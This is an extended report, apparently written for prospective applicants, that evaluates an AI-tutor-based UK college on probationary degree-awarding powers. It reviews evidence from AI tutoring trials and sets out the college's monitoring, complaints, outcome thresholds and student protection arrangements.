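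LSI could copy the design fairly easily. Each student tries both kinds of lesson, so the researchers can compare each person's two results and need fewer people than they would with separate groups. A module leader could teach half the students one topic in a live class and leave another to the AI tutor, then swap the topics for the other half. With a class of 30, the trial would still detect only a large effect.

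### Studying alone with a chatbot

Online students often have no class to attend, so it also matters whether an AI tutor improves on studying from a book alone. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam and offered a reward for doing well. Students who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher.

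Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. About half could use AI, and the researchers gave them ChatGPT accounts. Everyone then took a short test without any help.

The students with access to AI scored about seven percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. More of them also broke the rules of the test, and the researchers estimate that this cheating could explain about a fifth of the gain.

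Students took another test a week later, and this time nobody broke the rules. The AI group still scored about four points (0.21 SD) higher. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about seven times in 100, so a lasting benefit is likely but not certain.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average effect was 0.19 SD. In the example above, that would be about two marks out of 100.

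Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 percentage points, more than six times the effect the researchers measured. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed three points, which was close to the measured effect. Applicants who have never studied with an AI tutor therefore have reason to doubt their own expectations as well as the college's advertising.

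### AI tutors against human tutors

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors directly with human ones in summer 2026. The 2,383 adult participants, mostly students, first took a practice version of the GRE, an American test for entry to postgraduate study. Some then had an hour with one of 13 AI tutors. Others had an hour's video call with an expert human tutor, or watched videos unrelated to the test. Finally, they all answered a new set of questions on their own.

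People with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched the videos, which is between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The gain with AI was 0.6 of a point smaller than with human tutors, well inside the four-point margin that the researchers used to define equivalence. For verbal questions alone, the researchers couldn't establish that the AI tutors were as good as the human ones.

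The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the gains may not have lasted. They also did not include a group that spent the hour practising GRE questions alone, so some of the improvement could be due to practice rather than tutoring. The company Handshake AI funded the study and recruited the students through its platform.

Google ran a trial in UK schools with Eedi, an online maths platform, to test LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reported on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When pupils got a question wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others had a typed conversation with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some conversations. In the rest, LearnLM drafted them, and a qualified teacher approved or changed each one before the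 pupil saw it.

The best test of learning was the first question on the next topic. Pupils who had just worked with LearnLM got it right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent after a human tutor and 56 per cent after a hint. The advantage over the hint is more convincing than the advantage over human tutors, where the data are consistent with LearnLM being anywhere from about one percentage point worse to 12 points better.

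The teachers sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change, and later found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Their most common reason for changing a message was pace, at 44 per cent of edits. LearnLM would keep asking questions after a pupil had understood the point or lost patience, and the teacher would cut the conversation short. LSI's tutor also relies on Socratic questions, but no teacher reads its messages before they reach the student.

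The trial lasted seven weeks and measured short-term progress in maths, where questions have definite answers. Google and Eedi were also testing their own products.

### Good practice scores and worse exam scores

In an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that help from AI can harm learning (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The experiment took place in autumn 2023 and involved about 50 classes, each with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

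One group practised maths with a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT. A second group used a version with input from teachers, which gave hints instead of answers. The remaining pupils used their textbooks and notes.

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. If the textbook group had averaged 60 in the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. The researchers concluded that pupils had relied on the chatbot instead of learning to solve the problems.

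Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the pupils who got hints did 127 per cent better in practice, but their exam results were about the same as the textbook group's. LSI's tutor is more like the version that gave hints than the plain chatbot. The result should therefore ease concerns that LSI's tutor harms learning, but it is not evidence that the tutor improves it.

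This is a problem for any college that tracks students by their exercises. If LSI's students do the exercises with the tutor's help, a green mark on the staff dashboard could mean that they have learned the concept or that the tutor has led them to the answer. The students may not know which, since those who used AI in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they had learned. A short quiz with the tutor switched off, a week or two after each chapter, would give LSI and the student a better measure of what the student has learned.

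### Why the results differ

A tutor that makes students do the thinking usually works better than one that hands over answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered people towards using the same AI tool more actively, for instance through hints or compulsory note-taking. Later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them and showed no clear difference in the other two. In one of those two, students given written guidance on using AI well pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam.

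Their own experiment also suggests this. About six students had ChatGPT do the writing for them, and graders rated their essays far above those of students without AI. When the same students wrote another essay without help a week later, they no longer had an advantage. Students who had used ChatGPT mainly to explain things kept most of their lead on the test. But the first group was small, and because its members chose to use AI that way, they may also have been less interested in the topic.

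Fischer and colleagues made some students read the textbook by themselves before they could use an AI tutor, and let others use it throughout. The students with unrestricted access did better, by 0.21 SD, which is evidence against rationing access. A student stuck on page two gains little from struggling on to page ten before asking for help. Learning seems to depend on whether the tutor's replies leave the student with some work to do, and LSI can design for that without limiting when students use it.

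The order of the exercises may matter too. The Hechinger Report described a five-month online Python course in which every student had an AI tutor. For half of them, the software adjusted the difficulty of each problem to how they were doing, while the others went from easy to hard in a fixed order. The first group did better in the final exam. This is some of the best evidence for LSI's adaptive route through a module, although the students were at high school and the lead researcher invented the tutor.

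Other parts of the course affect what an AI tutor can achieve. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, studied AI help in maths practice. Results on a later test were most encouraging when they built the AI into mastery learning, where students must show that they understand a topic before moving on. Even then, the gains were marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

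Human supervision probably helped in the UK schools, where teachers judged when a pupil had had enough. The effect of a study's length is less clear. Students might lose interest in a new tool after a few weeks, or they might need several weeks to learn to use it well. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer ones. But few experiments last close to a year, so this finding doesn't show what would happen over a whole degree.

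Motivation may explain a lot of the rest. Middlebury paid its students to attend and entered them in a lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Students in Fischer's experiment also earned more if they did well. LSI's students have reasons to work too, including the £11,900 fee and the hope of a better job, but that job is a long way off while they are studying. In the trial across 19 universities, lecturers saw some students use the AI a lot and others try it only once.

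### How far the results apply to LSI

| Trial | What makes it relevant to LSI | The main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Similar subjects, many graduate classes, a full term | Lecturers carried on teaching |
| Harvard physics | AI replaced a class | Two supervised lessons for undergraduates |
| Contractor and Reyes | Adults decided how to use AI, with a test a week later | 35 minutes of study |
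| Northcutt and colleagues | AI tutored adults without a human checking its messages | One hour of preparation for a standard test |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Socratic questions about pupils' mistakes | Teachers checked every message |
| Bastani and colleagues | A tutor that gave hints instead of answers | School pupils and a model from 2023 |

The evidence is strongest for the first half of LSI's flipped learning. An AI tutor can introduce a technical topic, set problems and explain mistakes, and students will probably learn at least as much as from reading alone. The Harvard result suggests they might learn more than in a good class, though the study needs to be repeated with ordinary students over a whole module.

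There is much less support for leaving out the second half. The term-long gains came from courses that still had lecturers, and Kestin wants to use the tutor to improve class discussion, not replace it. The trials are reasonably encouraging if LSI's online students get regular live seminars, but they didn't test what happens when students mostly do exercises with avatars.

Tests of factual knowledge also cover only part of a master's degree. Students have to weigh evidence, defend a decision and complete a 60-credit project. The Middlebury essays come closest to this kind of work. Students who had used AI scored 0.24 SD higher on unaided essays a week later, but the difference could have been chance, and the essays took only 20 minutes to write.

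Most of the people in these trials were also much younger than LSI's typical applicant. Contractor and Reyes mention two experiments with people at work. In one, software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who had AI help did much worse when tested without it. In the other, senior patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant got better at working unaided, but junior ones did not. Perhaps experienced people can check and question what the AI produces, while beginners accept it.

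If that is right, an LSI student's background matters a great deal. A project manager with 15 years' experience might do very well on the project management course and badly on the machine learning course, with the same tutor and the same effort. LSI should look separately at the results of students new to a subject.

### Avatars

In most of these trials, people typed to the AI and read its replies. A good result for typed tutoring is not evidence that students learn from a talking avatar. Tutoring probably works because students have to answer questions, and an avatar that lectures may not require them to answer any.

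LSI could easily test its avatars by making two versions of a lecture with the same script and slides, one presented by the module leader and one by the avatar, and showing each student one version at random. A quiz a week later would show whether students who watched the avatar had learned as much as the others. The software could also record how many students stopped watching. The stakes are fairly low because students can choose written material instead.

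### Students who leave

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation (2026)* describes a trial of the Medly tutor with pupils preparing for science GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils with access to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. However, 929 pupils took the first test and 644 took the last one. The comparison group lost 33 per cent of its pupils, and the Medly group lost 28 per cent. This difference could have made Medly look better than it was if the comparison group lost mostly strong pupils, or worse if it lost mostly weak ones.

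Dropouts can also distort a college's results. Suppose 100 students start a master's and the 20 who find it hardest leave before the exams. The average mark goes up even though nobody has learned more. When LSI reports how well its students do, it should therefore count everyone who started.

Students on the flexible online route can take up to five years, so it may be a long time before anyone knows who has dropped out. A student who hasn't logged in for three months could be busy at work or could have dropped out. LSI could publish the share of each intake that passes a first module within six months, which would give applicants an early idea of how many students are keeping up.

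More AI will not necessarily keep people on a course. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Allen Nie and others, who offered a chatbot to students in a very large coding class. Average engagement fell, though the students who used the chatbot may have done better in the exam. An average like this can hide the difference between students who use the AI to learn more and those who stop participating. LSI's staff can use the dashboard to find inactive students and phone them.

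### What better models could change

Most of these trials used AI models that are now old. The Harvard and Turkish trials used models from 2023, and the students at Middlebury used GPT-4o. LearnLM was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only the GRE trial included models from 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

Better models should make fewer mistakes in advanced subjects, which matters more for a master's in machine learning than for school maths. They may also get better at detecting a student's mood and stopping their questions at the right time. Some old weaknesses came from missing information. For example, LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so it couldn't greet pupils it had helped before. LSI says its tutor keeps track of each student, so the company may already have solved that problem.

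Yet a more capable model doesn't necessarily teach better. The review of higher education studies found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT. In the GRE trial, the small open model Gemma 4 31B matched human tutors for about seven cents an hour. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21 an hour, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced similar gains for a twentieth of the price. These results are encouraging for LSI, because a thousand hours with GPT-5.5 Pro would cost more than the school's entire fee.

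Faster replies may also help students learn. On the GRE's maths questions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, and those who sent more messages got more practice problems right and improved more. GPT-5.5 Pro took about 31 seconds to reply, while the fastest tutor took two seconds. Northcutt and colleagues did not vary the speed on purpose, so something else about the tutors could explain the pattern. But a student who waits half a minute for every reply will get through fewer problems in an evening.

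Contractor and Reyes argue that students have AI write an essay when its version is good enough compared with what they could write themselves. Better models could therefore tempt more students to do this, especially those who care mainly about the grade. Students who give in will learn less than they would with a weaker model whose essays they had to rewrite entirely.

LSI can make its own tutor withhold answers, but not the other chatbots its students use. That is another reason to give more weight to supervised exams and conversations with academics.

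## Checking the course once it runs

Evidence of whether LSI's students learn has to come from the course itself, because trials of other AI tutors can't show it. In the first months, outsiders can check whether LSI has hired its staff and finished its software. Surveys, marks and external examiners' reports will come next, and then complaints. Outsiders will learn little about graduates' jobs before late 2028.

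LSI's New DAPs plan sets deadlines for the evidence LSI must produce, and some had passed before probation began. According to the Office for Students, minutes of LSI's Student Experience Committee were due in the last quarter of 2025, but LSI had no students then and planned to set up the committee only after recruiting some. The plan therefore needed at least a new timetable.

### The assessors' monitoring list

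The assessors scattered their requests for monitoring through the 2025 assessment report. The table brings the main ones together.

| What to monitor | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New academic leaders and committee members | Year One | A few people held several roles |
| Recruitment and development of teaching staff | Early in Year One | Staff had limited subject expertise |
| Completion of the AGS | Early in Year One | LSI was still building it |
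| Use of the digital and physical learning spaces | Year One | No students had used them |
| Exam adjustments for disabled students | Throughout, with an update in Year One | Everyone got the same 20 per cent extra time |
| Rules for overturning appeal and misconduct decisions | Year One | The rules were vague |
| Complaints, appeals, misconduct cases and marking | Once students enrol | There were no cases or marked work to examine |
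| Online and hybrid students' experience, including group work | Throughout | Online students would work with avatars instead of each other |
| Dignity, courtesy and respect in learning spaces | Throughout | No students had enrolled |
| Links between student support and course approval | Once support staff are in post | LSI had no director of student services |

LSI can't supply all of this on schedule, because the assessors wanted the experience of online and hybrid students monitored in Year One, but LSI had told them that hybrid courses would start in Year Three. Until then, LSI could usefully measure how often online students work with another person at all, by counting the live sessions and group tasks each student takes part in. Those counts would give it a baseline when the hybrid students arrive.

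### The missing change on AI

None of these requests covers the risk of relying too heavily on AI to support distance learners. In paragraph 284 of their report, however, the assessors wrote that the New DAPs plan "ought to be amended" to consider it. They based the warning on a note from LSI about its use of AI in teaching and assessment. They thought the approach was innovative and potentially effective, though "non-standard", and wanted LSI to monitor and carefully manage its AI tools.

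Four paragraphs later, the team concluded that LSI's arrangements for distance learners were robust. It left the AI risk out of both the summary table of changes at the front of the report and the overall conclusions.

The team may have forgotten to put the point in the summary table, or may have meant it only as advice. If the OfS asked LSI for an updated plan, as it did with the Academy of Live Technology, and worked from that table, it would not have asked for the change on AI. LSI's entry on the Office for Students' *Degree awarding powers* page doesn't mention an amended plan, but LSI could have amended it without an announcement, so applicants should ask whether it did.

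A useful amendment would include figures that LSI has to report. For example:

- how many tutor conversations academics have checked, and how many contained a serious error
- how many students have gone a month without speaking to a member of staff
- how long the tutor has been out of service, and what students did in the meantime
- what tests LSI ran before changing the underlying AI model

The plan should also state what LSI will do when a figure is bad. LSI might decide that if a chapter contains two serious errors, the module leader must reread all of it. Without such a rule, the school could collect the figures and still leave the chapter as it is.

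In November 2026, eight months after LSI received its powers, the regulator, the Office for Students, published advice on some of the same issues. *Making AI work for students* (2026) reports on research with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, which drew on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. It suggests that good practice is likely to include checking the quality of AI-supported teaching materials and feedback, and telling students where and how AI was used to develop them. The advice is not a condition of registration, but it gives students a reasonable standard to hold LSI to.

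### Staff and software

Staffing is the easiest thing to check early because it doesn't depend on results. Applicants can ask who leads each module now running, what background that person has in the subject and how many hours a week LSI pays them to work. A headcount isn't enough, because LSI could have the 15 staff it planned for its first year and still have nobody who knows deep learning well.

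Under LSI's rules, the director of student services chairs the Student Experience Committee, sits on the Academic Board and reports on problems that students raise through the support system. LSI had not filled the post when the assessors visited. If it is still empty, or if someone is covering it alongside another job, there may be no senior person to follow up students' criticisms.

LSI was due to finish the AGS by the end of 2025. The software handles complaints as well as teaching, so a serious fault could interrupt lessons and also make it harder to complain about losing them. Students therefore need a way to report problems outside the software. An applicant can ask to see a whole module in it, since a polished demonstration may cover only one chapter.

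The AGS lists the actions that committees have agreed, so it also offers a simple way to check whether LSI deals with problems. The Office for Students describes a system that records each action's owner, deadline and status, along with the evidence for closing it. The assessors found this credible but noted that LSI had not yet put it into operation. An assessor could pick one criticism from the first student survey and follow it through the AGS. If the action is marked "completed", a revised lesson or a new procedure should be attached.

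### Engagement and surveys

Once students start, the AGS will produce a lot of data on what they open, finish and get right. The most useful early figure may be the number who have stopped, such as how many of 30 students in their second month have done nothing for two weeks. It also matters whether someone has phoned them. Green marks on the dashboard are weaker evidence, because students may have earned them with the tutor's help.

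LSI plans surveys in the middle and at the end of each module, as well as surveys about the programme and the school. It also plans to use the national Postgraduate Taught Experience Survey. The assessors noticed that one of its policies instead named the equivalent survey for research students. This is a small mistake, but it could leave LSI without results to compare with other colleges'.

The mid-module survey is particularly useful because LSI can still fix things for the students who answer it. It should have separate questions about the tutor and the module leader. Otherwise, a student who likes one and never hears from the other will give an average score that describes neither. Students on the flexible route reach the midpoint at different times, so LSI would have to send each student the survey when they reach a set point, such as chapter five.

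One of LSI's targets for acting on student feedback is to respond to 90 per cent of it within a month. Its policy confusingly calls this the "student feedback response rate", which most people would take to mean the share of students who answer the survey. LSI could hit the target even if only three students replied, as long as it answered all three. It should publish both figures, because the students who don't reply may be the ones who have lost interest.

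A second target is to carry out 85 per cent of the Student Experience Committee's "actionable" recommendations within an academic year. On a 12-month course, most of the students who asked for a change would have left by then.

Even very good survey results wouldn't show that students are learning, so the school also needs to look at their marks.

### Marks and external examiners' reports

After each module, the module leader has to analyse the marks, the external examiner's comments and the student surveys, then suggest changes. Programme leaders do a similar review each year, which also covers how many students passed, failed or left. Their reviews go to the director of education, who reports on them to the Academic Board. In 2025 the director also chaired that board, so independent members will need to see the original reviews as well as the director's summary.

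Exam marks are better evidence of what students know than coursework marks. The Office for Students warned in November that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge it is meant to test. If a class averages 68 for the essay and 52 for the exam, an obvious possibility is that AI wrote some of the essays, though the exam may have been too hard or some students may be bad at exams. LSI should report the two averages separately for every module, because a single average of 60 would hide the difference.

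External examiners can compare LSI's students with those at other institutions more convincingly than anyone inside the school can. On LSI's template, they comment on teaching, assessment, organisation, skills and student engagement, but their main evidence is students' marked work. An examiner could therefore read good essays and report that standards are sound without seeing anything the AI tutor wrote.

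LSI could fix this with little extra work by adding 20 randomly chosen tutor conversations to the examiner's sample, with the students' names removed. An expert in machine learning would soon notice if the tutor explained something badly. In the plan the assessors saw, samples of examiners' reports were due from the last quarter of 2026, so if teaching did start in June, the first ones may exist by now. Students can ask for a copy, along with LSI's reply.

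### Two disputes over AI teaching

Two disputes from 2025 show what can go wrong when staff use AI to teach. Both happened at conventional universities.

In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a final-year student at Northeastern University in the United States, found an instruction in the middle of some lecture notes telling ChatGPT to "expand on all areas" and be more detailed. Hill (2025) reported in the New York Times article *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it* that Stapleton then went through the lecturer's slides and found distorted text, spelling mistakes and pictures of office workers with extra body parts. The course's rules banned students from using AI without permission.

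Stapleton filed a formal complaint about the undisclosed use of AI and other aspects of the teaching, and asked for a refund of more than $8,000, the fee for that course. After several meetings, the university refused in May, the day after her graduation ceremony.

The lecturer, Rick Arrowood, told Hill that he had put his existing materials through three AI tools to give them "a fresh look" and wished he had checked the results more closely. He had posted them online for students to review but had not used them in class. He realised they were flawed only when university officials questioned him. Arrowood now thinks lecturers should tell students when and how they use AI. Northeastern said it embraces AI in teaching. Its policy, which was new at the time, requires staff to acknowledge when they use AI and to check that its output is accurate and appropriate.

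Students at the University of Staffordshire confronted the university about being taught with AI-generated material, but the material stayed in place, according to Semafor. The university restricted students' own use of AI, and one student told the lecturer that students would be thrown out for handing in work made the same way.

Other academics thought Northeastern's critics went too far. Paul Shovlin of Ohio University compared AI-generated slides to the lesson plans and case studies that lecturers have long taken from publishers, provided the lecturer edits them. The comparison is fair, but publishers normally have an editor check the text first, and nobody had read Arrowood's notes carefully before they went to students.

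LSI is less open to the charge of hypocrisy than Northeastern, because it advertises its AI and lets students use AI too, but careless AI material is a bigger risk there. At Northeastern, a person led the discussions in the course that used such material, while at LSI a bad lesson could be most of what a student gets on that topic. Mistakes may also be harder to prove, because LSI's tutor words its explanations differently for each student, whereas everyone in Stapleton's class had the same notes. It is therefore worth saving any conversation that contains a mistake.

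Hill also describes a student at Southern New Hampshire University whose lecturer accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT next to an A grade. The exchange included the marking grid and a request for "really nice feedback". The lecturer said she read the essays and used ChatGPT as a guide. The student moved to another university after a second lecturer seemed to do the same. LSI's promise that academics do the marking would lose much of its value if students found something similar in their feedback, which is another reason for a clear written rule on markers' use of AI.

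### What a college has to tell applicants

Consumer protection law requires a college to give applicants the information they need to make an informed choice. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces that law, advises universities that this includes how they deliver the course, the number and type of contact hours, the expected workload, the assessment methods and the general experience or status of the teaching staff. The OfS requires registered colleges to take account of this guidance.

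LSI is open about using an AI tutor in place of lectures, but the details it publishes about human teaching are vague. An applicant would learn more from a sentence such as "ten live seminars of one hour and two individual meetings of 30 minutes per module" than from a general promise of support.

Information a college gives applicants before they enrol can become part of their contract, and the college generally needs their agreement to change it later. Applicants therefore benefit from saving the course page and any emails about teaching hours on the day they accept a place. Students who sign up online usually have 14 days to cancel.

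The rules may soon be stricter. In September, Dickinson (2026) wrote in *OfS wants students to complain more. AI is about to oblige* that the OfS had finished consulting on a new condition of registration, partly meant to make it easier for students to complain. Decisions were due in the autumn, and the OfS proposed applying the fairness requirements from the day it published them. Anyone running a college should check whether it has published them.

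### Where complaints go

An LSI student has to complain to LSI first. The school's policy follows national guidance that a college should finish handling a formal complaint or appeal within 90 calendar days. That is three-quarters of a four-month semester, so a student may well finish a bad module before getting an answer. It makes sense to raise problems with the module leader early and in writing.

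The assessors questioned two of LSI's rules. One lets the president overturn a decision to reject an academic appeal if it is "manifestly unreasonable". This can only help the student, but it gives the president, one of the founders, the last word on what may be an academic question. The other rule covers misconduct panels' decisions. According to one passage of the assessment, the Academic Board cannot overturn them, but in another the assessors ask when it may. LSI offered to clarify its rules, and the assessors wanted this checked in Year One.

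A student who is still unhappy at the end can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales for free. It can look at whether a college followed its own rules and treated the student fairly, but it won't decide whether an essay deserved 65 instead of 58. A complaint that LSI failed to provide the seminars it advertised would suit the OIA much better than one about a mark. Students can also report a problem to the OfS, but it doesn't settle individual cases.

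The OIA received 4,234 complaints in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and a fifth of complainants got a favourable outcome, according to Dickinson. It couldn't consider 20 per cent of complaints, 70 per cent of those because the student had complained too early. Most of these students had started their college's own procedure but given up waiting for it to finish. So about one complaint in seven failed for a reason the student could have avoided, at least where the college wasn't causing the delay.

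A low number of complaints to the OIA would not show that LSI is doing well. The national rate in 2025 was about 166 per 100,000 students. At that rate, a college with 350 students would average one complaint every 21 months, and a college with 30 students would average one every 20 years. Complaints made to the college itself are more informative, but Dickinson points out that those figures usually appear in reports to academic boards that hardly anyone outside can read. LSI could publish how many complaints it receives, what they are about and how long it takes to answer them.

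Complaints could rise without teaching having got worse. Dickinson argues that AI makes it much easier to write a long, legalistic complaint, and that students' union advisers are already seeing more of them, though he accepts that the evidence is only anecdotal so far. LSI's students will be more used to AI than most. The school should look at what the complaints are about, and especially at how many it upholds.

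### Completion and jobs

The OfS also judges colleges on what happens to their students. It sets minimum percentages, called numerical thresholds, for three outcomes. The table gives the thresholds for taught master's degrees, taken from *Student outcomes* (Office for Students, 2023), with the University of Liverpool's plain definitions.

| Outcome | Meaning | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|---|
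| Continuation | Students progress through the course | 80% | 65% |
| Completion | Students receive an award | 80% | 65% |
| Progression | Graduates get graduate-level jobs | 70% | 85% |

A college that falls below a threshold doesn't automatically break the rules. The OfS first considers the college's circumstances and may decide that its outcomes are good enough. Whether LSI's students count as full-time or part-time will make a big difference, because a continuation rate of 70 per cent is below the full-time threshold but above the part-time one.

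Suppose LSI enrols 30 full-time students. To reach the 80 per cent threshold, 24 of them have to continue. If one more student leaves because of a new baby or a new job, the rate falls to 77 per cent and LSI misses the threshold.

Chance alone can easily produce a misleading result. A good course with 30 students, each with an 85 per cent chance of continuing, would miss the threshold about 15 per cent of the time. An otherwise identical poor course, where each student's chance is 70 per cent, would reach it about 16 per cent of the time.

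If 24 out of 30 students continue, the course's true continuation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 per cent. If the same share of 350 students continued, the range would narrow to about 75 to 84 per cent. The Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 20* has one annex on statistical confidence and another on context, so the regulator is aware of the problem, but newspapers and applicants may not be.

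Job figures will be even less reliable. If 24 students graduate and half of them answer a survey about their work, each of the 12 responses changes the result by about eight percentage points. Many of LSI's students will have had professional jobs before they enrolled. A project manager who is still a project manager after the course may count as a success, even if the degree made no difference. LSI should ask graduates whether their role or pay has changed, and whether they think the course helped.

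The timing of the national Graduate Outcomes survey is also awkward, because it contacts people about 15 months after they finish. A full-time student who began in June 2026 would be contacted in late 2028, and a part-time student in late 2029, only months before LSI's powers expire.

LSI aims for at least 80 per cent of students to graduate "within the expected timeframe". That presumably means 12 months on the full-time course, which is demanding, but it could mean anything up to five years on the flexible route. LSI needs to define the timeframe for each route before it reports a result.

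One advantage of small numbers is that if six students leave, someone can phone all six. If four of them independently said they never spoke to an academic, LSI would learn more from that than from the continuation rate, and could act on it the same week. LSI can also combine several intakes to get a steadier percentage, as long as it hasn't changed the course much between them.

### How probation can end

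Assessors should return in the fourth year, which starts in March 2029. LSI can then receive Full DAPs, get up to 12 more months to fix its shortcomings, or lose its powers.

Recent cases are mildly encouraging. The Office for Students lists end-of-probation reports for three colleges in 2025, and all three kept the power to award degrees. The London Interdisciplinary School and the Engineering and Design Institute London moved to Full DAPs. The College of Legal Practice had its order extended by 36 months, to April 2028. A college that has fallen short can get an extension of at most 12 months, so the college may have passed, but the OfS's summary doesn't describe the outcome as Full DAPs. None of the three is known to have replaced its lectures with AI, so their success is weak evidence about LSI's chances.

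The OfS can also attach conditions for financial reasons, even if a college teaches well. It gave Warwickshire College indefinite powers but barred it from validating or subcontracting courses because it doubted the college's long-term finances.

Decisions can come very late. The OfS extended the drama school Lamda's order on 24 October 2024, a week before it was due to expire. Lamda now has indefinite powers, but an LSI student due to finish in spring 2030 could face the same wait without knowing whether the school will be able to award the degree.

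### What protects students if LSI loses its powers

Degrees LSI has already awarded would remain valid. Current students would depend on LSI's student protection plan, which the OfS requires it to publish. Such a plan sets out the risks to students' courses and how the college would respond, for instance by teaching until everyone has finished, helping students transfer or paying refunds.

Each of these would be harder than usual at LSI. If it kept teaching, it would need a university willing to award degrees for a course taught mostly by software. If students transferred, the new university would decide how many of their credits to recognise. Another college could hire LSI's lecturers but would struggle to take over its teaching without the AGS. LSI should therefore arrange in advance for the software to keep running, and for Geeks to continue its contracted work, if the school closes.

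LSI can only pay refunds if it has the money, so applicants can ask whether it has set aside funds for them or would have to rely on its founders. This matters more for students with a government loan, because people who have already had a Master's Loan can't normally get another. If they had spent it on an unfinished LSI degree, they might have to pay for a replacement themselves. A student with 60 or 120 credits could at least ask for a postgraduate certificate or diploma while LSI still had the power to award one.

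A smaller risk for graduates is that LSI may not keep a permanent record of their degrees. The Office for Students reports that LSI will keep data for up to six years and final programme information indefinitely, but it isn't clear whether the six-year limit covers the record of who received a degree. An employer might want to check that record in 2045. Graduates should keep their certificates and full transcripts, and LSI should arrange for another body to hold its award records if it closes.
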